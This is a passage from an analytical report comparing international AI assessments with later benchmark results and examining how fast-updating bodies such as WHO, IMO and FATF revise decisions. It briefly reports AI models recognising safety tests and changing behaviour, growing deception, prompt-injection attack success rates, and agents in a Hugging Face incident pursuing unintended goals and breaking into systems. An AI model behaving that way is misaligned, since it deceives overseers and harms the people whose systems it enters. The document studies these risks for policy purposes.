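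The charge of overreach is weak against the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies, let alone dictate them. It is stronger against the Dialogue, because governments could come to feel bound by its "common understandings". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this narrower point to the Security Council in September 2026, saying that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position at the same meeting. The complaint about transparency is harder to judge. The UN published its criteria and three of its agencies reviewed the candidates, but the Secretary-General then presented a single list of 40 names.

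American opposition did not delay the panel, because the Assembly can decide by vote. OECD decisions need the agreement of all members, so an American objection could have stopped the 2024 revision of the Principles. The OECD's text therefore has American support. The UN panel, however, has to report on an industry whose leading companies are mostly in a country that voted against the panel. This may make it harder for the panel to get information, particularly since it has no power to demand any.

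### A definition and its copies

International texts often outlast the circumstances in which they were written, because other people copy them. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) follows the definition of AI through four documents and argues that people have gradually disappeared from it.

| Text | Where objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
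| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate" returns |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems act "with varying degrees of autonomy" |

The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio objects that this presents AI as something nobody made, and that policies based on a widely used report will repeat the omission.

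The criticism is partly right. The OECD had no technical need to drop the word "designed" in 2023, and the EU restored it the following year without apparent harm. The case for dropping "human-defined" is stronger, because developers train current models on examples and feedback instead of writing out every goal. In the Hugging Face incident, agents pursued a goal their developers had not intended. A definition limited to human-defined objectives might exclude the behaviour that most worries the panel.

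Salvaggio also relies heavily on one sentence. The OECD's definition is part of a text that makes the people and organisations behind an AI system accountable for it. The UN report, as Salvaggio acknowledges, names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. Anyone who read either document in full would struggle to conclude that nobody is responsible.

However, a legislature that copies the definition usually doesn't copy the rest. The US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD's 2019 text, including the reference to human-defined objectives, and Congress did not update it when the OECD revised its definition in 2023. The EU put the newer version into binding law. The UN panel's definition lists actions among the outputs of an AI system, but the OECD's and the EU's do not. The outputs that the OECD and the EU list are only examples,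 so a court could probably apply either definition to an agent that books flights or breaks into a server. OECD members could add "actions" in a few weeks, but the EU would have to amend a regulation.

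## International AI reports checked against later results

The International AI Safety Report has had two full editions and the UN panel has published one report, so readers can now compare what they told governments with what happened next. Their figures for what AI can do went out of date within months. Most of their warnings about missing evidence still stand, although such warnings are hard to get wrong.

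### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley Park summit, according to a press release for the report. The report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models. Staff at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, share the secretariat's work.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to the government-nominated advisory panel, a group of senior academics, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues say the writers took up comments "where appropriate", so developers could comment on an assessment of their own products but could not block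 it.

Governments also cannot block the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues listed panel members from 30 countries in the first edition, including an official from the US Department of Commerce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, lists 29 countries plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. Only the United States dropped off the list. The report still came out on schedule, though an assessment of an industry led by American companies probably loses some influence without the US government.

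### From yearly reports to Key Updates

| Publication | Date | Subject | Prepared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | Seoul summit |
| First report | January 2025 | The same, in full | Paris summit |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Capabilities and some risks | No summit |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | No summit |
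| Second report | 3 February 2026 | Risks at the frontier | India summit |

The date of the first update comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), and the date of the second report comes from a press release by the International AI Safety Report (2026). The longer reports have followed the AI summit calendar, which is unrelated to when companies release models.

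The first edition was already behind the latest results when it appeared. Its authors stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. In a short added note, Bengio described o3's breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to assume that AI had gained capabilities since the authors assessed its risks. He also suggested that giving models more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limits. That suggestion held up well. By October 2025 the authors were attributing many of the year's biggest gains to this method and to new kinds of training after the initial stage.

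In October 2025 the International AI Safety Report began issuing updates between its yearly editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Key Update* that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the example of models that reason step by step. These were a recent development with uncertain implications when the first report came out, and by October millions of people used them daily. The chair said in a press release for the report that he aimed to give decision-makers timely updates before the next full edition.

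The second edition is also narrower than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest and because the UN panel would cover the broader effects. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the report with the subjects least suited to a yearly schedule, which is adequate for several of those it dropped.

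The series had three publications in less than four months, but nothing appears to have come out in the ten months since February 2026, and no date for a third edition seems to be public. The latest edition used evidence published before December 2025, which is now at least a year old.

### What the UN panel found

The UN panel's July 2026 report covers far more than the most advanced AI systems. According to the report, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has another 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. AI systems serve only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. None of this is likely to change much within a year.

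The panel found the clearest benefits where people used a tool built for one task and an institution could act on the results. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network followed up the patients. The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave only hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. A better chatbot might change the size of the effect, but the tool's design should still matter.

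The report was fairly current on cybersecurity. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos and other models found flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. That evidence was about two months old when the panel published the report.

Four months is a short time to write such a broad report, and the report shows small signs of haste. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the base year is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States. These discrepancies don't affect the argument, but a slower review would probably have caught them.

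The panel's findings are not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members contributed to the first International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

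### Scores and task lengths

Humanity's Last Exam gives the longest series of comparable figures. The test has about 2,500 difficult questions, written by experts in more than 100 subjects. Bengio and colleagues reported that models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% of them correctly and that the best models reached about 26% by August 2025. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a top score of 45%. In November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

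The October 2025 update was accurate when it came out, but thirteen months later its top score of about 26% was far out of date, as one model was answering nearly three-quarters of the questions correctly. Some of that rise may be because Anthropic let its model use tools. The research group FutureHouse also estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the answer key are probably wrong. Such errors hardly mattered at 26%, but they matter more as scores approach the maximum, because a model can lose marks for correct answers.

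| Measure | Earlier assessment | Later figures | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26% (August 2025) | 45% (UN panel, July 2026); 74.2% (Anthropic, November 2026) | Anthropic's model used tools |
| FrontierMath | About 25% (October 2025) | 88% (UN panel, July 2026) | Sources disagree on the starting score |
| Reproducing known software flaws | Almost 30% (October 2025) | 83.1% (UN panel, July 2026) | Probably the same test; the earlier figure allows one attempt |
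| Coding tasks, 50% success | Just over 2 hours (February 2026) | About a work week (METR, November 2026) | METR used newer, harder tasks |
| Coding tasks, 80% success | About half an hour (February 2026) | 5 to 11 hours | Extrapolated from METR's chart, not measured |
| Doubling time of task length | About 7 months (February 2026) | 4–7 months (UN panel, July 2026); 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | The first is an average over six years |

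FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. Bengio and colleagues put the best result at the start of 2025 at about 10%, while the UN panel put it at 19%, perhaps because they relied on different models or runs. From either starting point, a rise to 88% is a very large gain.

AI also improved faster than experts had forecast. The February 2026 report cited a study in which experts saw an even chance of AI reaching 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Less than five months after that report came out, the UN panel reported a score of 88%, about three and a half years ahead of the 2030 date. The panel's figure covers three tiers of problems and the forecast covers only the undergraduate level, but the other tiers are presumably harder, so the forecast was probably still too low.

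The doubling time is a more awkward case because the authors' own figures already implied the faster rate. In October 2025 they wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which means doubling about every four and a half months. In February 2026 they gave the long-run figure of about seven months and used it to project that AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030, 80% of the time. They had a fair reason to prefer the longer record, since the recent trend rested on few models, but the recent rate would have been the better guide. The UN panel's range of four to seven months served readers better. Doubling every four months implies eightfold growth in a year, compared with tenfold at METR's November rate and a little over threefold at the slow end of the panel's range.

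The February report's "just over two hours" seems to be the August 2025 figure that had already appeared in the October update. If so, it was also nearly six months old on publication, although the report included evidence up to the end of November.

The statement about half-hour coding tasks is harder to judge. At the report's own rate, half an hour would have grown to a little over an hour and a half by December 2026. Ramez Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart, which use the same 80% reliability, come to about five and eleven hours. But his estimates for real work inside two AI companies were 9 and 16 minutes. The half-hour figure was therefore far too low for tidy tests but still too high for ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the test tasks leave out the incomplete information and limited resources of real projects, and this warning has proved much more accurate than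 the half-hour figure.

Another forecast in the February report is still unresolved. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that progress would triple in speed, fitting six years of advances like those from 2018 to 2024 into two. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. In the UN panel's report, a combined index of about 40 benchmarks has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and METR's doubling time has fallen by almost half from its long-run average. Both are marked accelerations, but neither is threefold so far.

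### What AI supposedly could not do

The February 2026 report lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Such lists are useful to officials, who often want to know which problems can wait, but they are risky because a single success can prove an entry wrong.

| AI could not, in February 2026 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out projects of several days alone | METR found models completing week-long tasks half the time | Partly overtaken |
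| Solve mathematics and science problems that need new insight | AI helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture by July 2026 | Overtaken |
| Write without false statements, very reliably | The UN panel still found fluent text easier to produce than factual text | Held to July 2026 |
| Do useful physical work, such as housework | The UN panel still listed physical systems as a weakness | Held to July 2026 |
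| Perform equally well in languages with little digital text | The UN panel found that safeguards are weaker in them too | Held, and sharpened |

The entry on new insight was out of date after about five months. Mathematicians using Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as the product of a search through many cases.

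The entry on long projects is only partly wrong, since a model that fails half the time still needs supervision, and no model did Epoch AI's own work to the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Capabilities remain uneven, as both assessments said, but the strongest ones have improved a lot.

In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI had significant weaknesses in carrying out complete cyberattacks without human guidance. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without help. The 2025 statement is therefore out of date, even though the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave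 them extra access at the start.

Both the February report and the UN panel's report cite a test of AI research engineering in which agents beat humans on two-hour tasks but did less well on eight-hour ones. To keep readers from being misled by an old result, the panel added that models had improved since, so the result was "a floor, not a ceiling". A government can safely use such a result for years as a minimum estimate of what agents can do, but not for long as a maximum.

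### Tests, control and a real incident

Successive assessments became more certain that AI models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that a small number of studies had shown this, mostly under laboratory conditions, and stressed that the implications were uncertain. By February 2026 they described the behaviour as more common. In July the UN panel wrote that deception was "increasingly observed in practice" and that leading systems were getting better at recognising tests. In early December OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator. Later reports supported the original finding, and Bengio and colleagues were right to publish it while the evidence was thin.

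If models behave differently when tested, testing them before release becomes less informative. The February report described this behaviour as part of an "evaluation gap", along with tests that are too tidy or that leak into training data. The First Key Update had already cited an analysis of a popular coding test in which models reproduced up to 35% of the problem text word for word, a sign of memorisation. Meanwhile, governments wanted more testing before release. In July, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it.

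The main concern in the February report was that dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed until after release. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer happened earlier, while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents. The evaluation itself caused harm, a risk not covered in the report's summary.

It is less clear whether the incident overturned what the report had said about control. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. But the panel defined loss of control more broadly, to include cases where humans cannot reliably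 direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop the agents, so the February statement still holds under its own definition. Even so, a reader who knew only that systems "lacked" these capabilities would have had a poor idea of what was possible five or six months later.

### Jobs and safeguards

Findings about employment have changed very little. In October 2025 the authors saw minimal effects on total jobs and wages, with a possible decline for young workers in some occupations, and they wrote much the same in February 2026. In July the UN panel gave firmer numbers, reporting that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed effects near zero. The panel also warned that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs that have other causes.

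Faster editions would probably not have helped much here. The panel describes a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters estimated how much AI would raise US productivity. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed over how workplaces and labour markets would absorb it. The latest benchmark scores would not settle that question, but better statistics might, and the panel recommends that developers give national statistical offices more data.

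Experiments are slow too. Both the October update and the February report cite a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The study had only 16 participants and used tools that developers have since replaced several times. The result may no longer be true, but checking it requires another experiment, and the reports can only include what researchers have already measured.

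The evidence on safeguards is no better. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with published frameworks for managing severe risks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. They could not say how well these frameworks prevented harm, and gave as one reason that companies release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions. The UN panel reached the same view about seven months later, writing that the many existing governance instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness".

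The November 2025 update reported that attackers who hide instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. The UN panel later reported a success rate of up to 84% for similar attacks. The panel's figure is the highest result for agents that write code, while the update's figure describes major models more generally, so the difference does not show that defences got worse. The update found that the attack success rates that developers reported had fallen slightly over time.

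### Five years between reports

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is much slower by design. Its expert panels report every five years, in 2016, 2021 and most recently November 2026. The 2021 report appeared more than a year before ChatGPT and remained the latest edition for four years after ChatGPT's release.

On the simple model of age at use, publishing a report every five years adds 30 months to the average age of its evidence, on top of the time it takes to write. A capability that doubled every seven months would grow nearly twentyfold in those 30 months, so such a report is unsuitable for finding out what the best model can do.

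AI100 instead aims to follow the effects of AI over a century. Its 2021 panel answered a list of standing questions, such as how the public sees AI and what its most pressing dangers are, so that later panels can return to them. A fixed list would also help readers of the annual assessments see what had changed, even if the answers soon went out of date. Comparing the assessments' findings on coding took some work because the success rate they used changed from one publication to the next.

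### What the comparison cannot show

The findings that lasted were mostly explanations, rough directions and admissions of ignorance, while those that failed were mostly scores, rates and claims that AI could not do something. Specific claims were still worth making. A statement that evidence is thin stays true until somebody collects more, so it can last for years without helping anyone decide anything. A precise figure that holds for six months may be more useful to a minister who reads it in the first week.

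The comparison is also biased towards showing that the reports were too cautious. Companies compete on benchmarks and publish new scores when they do well, so claims about benchmark performance get checked. Nobody has the same incentive to repeat a study of household robots or of hallucination in minor languages, so some of the findings marked as held may not have been tested again.

An outdated figure also doesn't prove that its authors were too cautious, because any snapshot of a growing quantity will look low after a few months. Forecasts are a fairer test of caution because they are meant to allow for growth. The two that can be judged so far, the FrontierMath estimate and the seven-month projection, were both too low. That fits the pattern of restraint that Brysse and colleagues saw among climate scientists, but two forecasts about related skills are very little evidence.

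Finally, a report can be accurate and still direct attention to the wrong thing. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the UN panel chose the Hugging Face incident for its first brief. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model, and so drew attention away from legal liability. The criticism is somewhat too strong, since the panel did say the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. But the panel also made a judgement about priorities when it considered the agents' own goals the graver concern. Later measurements could confirm every fact in the brief without settling whether governments should start with the models or with the companies that run them.

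## International bodies that update quickly

Some international bodies change their decisions within months and have done so for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) chooses the viruses for influenza vaccines twice a year. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, revises its lists of problem countries about every four months. Two treaties, on the ozone layer and on safety at sea, let governments tighten technical rules without waiting for every country to ratify the change. These examples show that international agreement can be quick, but their subjects differ from AI in important ways.

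### Influenza vaccines

Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so last winter's vaccine may work badly next winter. WHO convenes experts each February to recommend viruses for the northern hemisphere's next vaccine, and each September for the southern hemisphere's. Most participants in the September meeting come from the laboratories of WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (WHO, 2026). These laboratories study circulating viruses all year, so most of the evidence already exists when the experts meet.

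WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) came out on 27 February and included virus detections up to 8 February, a production lag of 19 days. Some laboratory tests, however, used viruses from the previous autumn. If an AI assessment had the same lag and came out every six months, its newest evidence would be 3.6 months old on average, compared with nine months for a yearly report with a three-month lag.

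Governments gave up very little authority to get this speed. National or regional authorities still approve the vaccines used in each country, and they can approve a different composition if they disagree with WHO. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator, considered WHO's data and issued its own advice 27 days later in *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026).

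Even so, the schedule was too slow for the winter of 2025–26. WHO had chosen the northern vaccine in February 2025, and that summer a new group of H3N2 viruses, subclade K, emerged and spread around the world. In laboratory tests, antibodies from ferrets infected with one of the vaccine viruses still blocked that virus when diluted 320 times, but they blocked subclade K only when diluted no more than 40 times. Blood from vaccinated people also reacted significantly less to many recent H3N2 viruses. These tests show that the vaccine was a poor match, but they don't measure how many people fall ill.

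The experts adjusted quickly. In September 2025 they chose a closer relative of subclade K for the southern hemisphere's vaccine, listed in WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), and in February 2026 they recommended subclade K itself for the northern hemisphere. But manufacturers need about six months to produce a vaccine, so people in the north had to wait until autumn 2026, more than a year after the virus appeared. Extra meetings would have helped only if manufacturers could also have produced the vaccine faster.

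Regulators and manufacturers seem slower to drop a flu vaccine component than to replace one. Some flu vaccines for 2025–26 still contained a B/Yamagata virus, although WHO knew of no confirmed circulation of that lineage after March 2020.

### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits governments to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each government must usually ratify changes to a treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Article 2 of the protocol lets the parties skip ratification for changes, called adjustments, that only tighten the timetable for a listed substance or correct the figure for how much ozone it destroys.

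Three expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The panels produce full assessments at least every four years, and the technology panel also reports every year. Parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they decide on it. They must try to reach consensus first, but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails.

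At first, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest users considerable influence. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, according to a note in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty.

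The parties used this power in Copenhagen in November 1992 to bring forward the planned end of chlorofluorocarbon production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties, and they took effect the following September, ten months after the meeting. Another set, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). If each country had needed to ratify the 1996 deadline, some could have avoided it by not ratifying.

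The procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty that worked the same way could quickly lower a threshold for a known risk, but would need a slower procedure to cover a new kind of system.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. Its main safety treaty, SOLAS, covers matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and radios. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

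The 1974 version reversed the default. Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the rules, which work as follows for most technical amendments:

1. IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the governments present and voting.
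3. Governments have two years to object, or as little as one year if the committee so decides.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later.

A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but other countries need not recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. This is a serious inconvenience for ships that visit foreign ports. A government can also exempt itself for up to a year. The treaty's basic articles still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of governments, so governments have delegated only the technical detail.

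The International Maritime Organization (IMO) says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it took just over a year of intense work, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual (2002), before a conference of 108 governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002. The rules took effect on 1 July 2004, 34 months after the attacks. That was fast for binding global rules, but it would be a long wait after a serious AI incident.

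Routine changes can take longer because IMO prefers to bring them in on a four-year cycle. Constant small changes would burden shipowners, who have to plan refits and buy equipment. IMO's *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* allows shorter periods in exceptional circumstances.

Tacit acceptance has not helped IMO pass its climate rules. In 2023 its members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050. In April 2025 a majority approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with a charge on ships that missed their targets. They planned to adopt it that October and bring it into force in 2027.

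Before the October meeting, three US cabinet members rejected the plan and threatened retaliation that could include sanctions and higher port fees, S&P Global reported. At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring governments to accept the rules explicitly, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the draft contained fixed dates starting just after a 16-month tacit acceptance period. If each government had to ratify the rules, some of those dates might pass before the rules took effect, if they ever did.

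The member states voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision on the proposal for a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*. The vote also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package.

Governments failed again in December 2026, agreeing only on an outline for a new text that would take effect in 2029, two years later than originally planned, as Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. The new text is also weaker and may still not win a majority, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended not forcing a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make it harder to write the guidelines and verification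 rules that come next.

Safety work continued during the dispute. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted new radio and navigation rules that will take effect on 1 January 2028, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *SC No 8 of 2026* (2026). Tacit acceptance saves time only after governments adopt a text, so it works well for radio rules but can't help with a carbon charge that governments cannot agree to adopt.

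### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its members meet in plenary three times a year and update two lists of countries. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), countries on the first list have committed to fixing weaknesses in their controls by agreed dates while FATF monitors them. FATF asks other governments to take stronger precautions against countries on the second list, which are currently North Korea and Iran, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces closer checks.

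FATF changes its lists often. It took South Africa, Nigeria and two other countries off the grey list in October 2025. In February 2026 it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, and in June it removed Algeria and Namibia after successful inspections. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco but kept Vietnam on the list, warning the country about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

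Such changes have consequences almost immediately. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) shows that the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau told American banks about the October decisions on the day FATF made them. The bureau expects banks to consider FATF's view of a country when they review their policies. No legislature has to pass anything, and FATF is not based on a treaty.

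FATF's members decide by consensus, so members' objections can hold up a decision. But most of the countries on its lists are not members. Of the twelve that joined or left the grey list at those four meetings, only South Africa is a member in its own right. Members can agree more easily when the government under scrutiny has no vote, but this also makes the process less fair.

FATF can update its lists faster than the evidence about a country changes. According to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), Monaco had been on the grey list since June 2024. It left after 28 months. FATF had found Monaco's reforms substantially complete by mid-October, but Monaco still had to wait for the plenary. Three meetings a year are enough because laws, courts and bank supervisors rarely change much in four months.

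### What makes fast updating possible

| Body | Who decides | If a state objects | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (influenza) | Experts recommend; national or regional regulators approve | It can approve a different vaccine | About six months, for manufacture |
| Montreal Protocol | Parties, by consensus or a special two-thirds vote | The adjustment still binds it | Eight and ten months in two cases |
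| IMO (SOLAS) | Two-thirds of governments voting in committee | It can opt out; enough objections stop the amendment | Usually 18–24 months |
| FATF | Members, by consensus | Members can hold up agreement; most listed countries have no vote | Almost immediate |

These bodies repeatedly answer the same narrow questions, such as which viruses to put in a vaccine or how soon to stop making a chemical. Governments agreed on the aim in advance and authorised someone to make the detailed decisions. Laboratories, expert panels or inspectors supply evidence between meetings, so each decision starts from shared data.

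Of the four bodies, only IMO treats a state's silence as consent. The other three do not need individual states to consent after a decision, because the decision either already binds states or is only advice. WHO and FATF, the two without binding power, also decide fastest. Their advice still has force because regulators and banks act on it.

Four examples of fast bodies can't prove that these conditions cause speed, since a slow body might meet several of them too. IMO's history is better evidence, because safety amendments that would once have waited indefinitely began to take effect when it changed the acceptance rule. The climate dispute then showed the limits of the rule. Members shared a target for 2050 but disagreed about who should pay, so a settled goal has to include some agreement on how to share the costs.

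Setting up a fast procedure can take years. Governments adopted the SOLAS treaty in November 1974, but it did not enter into force until May 1980, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*. There is not yet a global AI treaty with annexes that governments could update by tacit acceptance.

### How AI differs

Every health ministry wants a vaccine that matches next winter's virus, but governments want many different things from AI, including growth, military strength, protection from accidents and a share of the industry. At the UN's first Global Dialogue, they disagreed even about what AI governance should cover. Limits on frontier models would also fall mainly on the few countries whose companies build them, so the question of costs is at least as hard to settle as it is in shipping.

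Data about AI are also harder to share than data about influenza. Influenza infects people everywhere, so public laboratories can study samples from their own patients. A few companies own much of the evidence about frontier models, and the UN's scientific panel has no right to demand it.

Disputed measurements seem less of an obstacle, because influenza experts make recommendations despite them. In February 2026, ferret antibodies against the existing H1N1 vaccine viruses recognised the newest strains well, but blood from vaccinated people reacted significantly less to some of them. The experts still made a recommendation, which they could revise at a later meeting. An AI body could also make decisions despite disputed benchmark scores, if it reports the test setup and can soon correct its decisions.

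Great-power rivalry is the most serious difference between shipping and AI. American pressure and divisions among members were enough to stall IMO's climate rules, even though ship fuel has far less military value than AI. Opt-outs would also do more damage in AI, because the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If an AI treaty copied IMO's tonnage rule but counted computing power, the United States could block any amendment alone. Without such a rule, it could opt out, and the amendment would leave most of the industry uncovered.

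Finally, AI changes faster than ships. In 18 months, the short end of IMO's usual range, the time horizon of the best models grows sixfold at METR's long-run rate and 32-fold at its faster rate. A rule that specified a capability level could be badly out of date by the day it took effect.

### Parts of AI governance that fit

Supporters of fast international agreements can reply that nobody needs to govern all of AI through one procedure. Incident reporting is perhaps their best example. It is a narrow issue, and rival governments can benefit from learning how an AI agent escaped its restrictions, even if they disagree about almost everything else. A duty to report also stays relevant as models improve, because it depends on an event rather than a level of capability.

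Shipping offers a close precedent, because ships' lost containers, which can endanger other vessels, must now be reported. The International Maritime Organization's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* attributes this requirement to amendments to its safety treaty, SOLAS, and its pollution treaty. A similar duty to report AI incidents would supply some of the shared data needed for other decisions. It would be harder to enforce, because a company may not notice that its agent has entered someone else's system, whereas a crew can count missing containers. Governments would also want exceptions for military and intelligence work, which could cover some of the worst incidents.

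Existing sector bodies can handle some AI too. IMO's safety committee adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, according to *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. States that disagree about general-purpose AI still agree that crewless ships should avoid collisions.

Test methods fit the pattern reasonably well, because governments can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what score should stop a release. Influenza laboratories regularly replace their reference viruses as the old ones become less informative, and AI laboratories could likewise replace test questions that models had mastered or memorised. Meeting every six months would be often enough to be useful. Secrecy would be a bigger problem than in influenza work, because developers could train their models on a published test, and a detailed test of biological or hacking skills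 could help an attacker. The laboratories would therefore have to share the most important tests privately, including with laboratories in rival states.

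## Trials of faster scientific assessment

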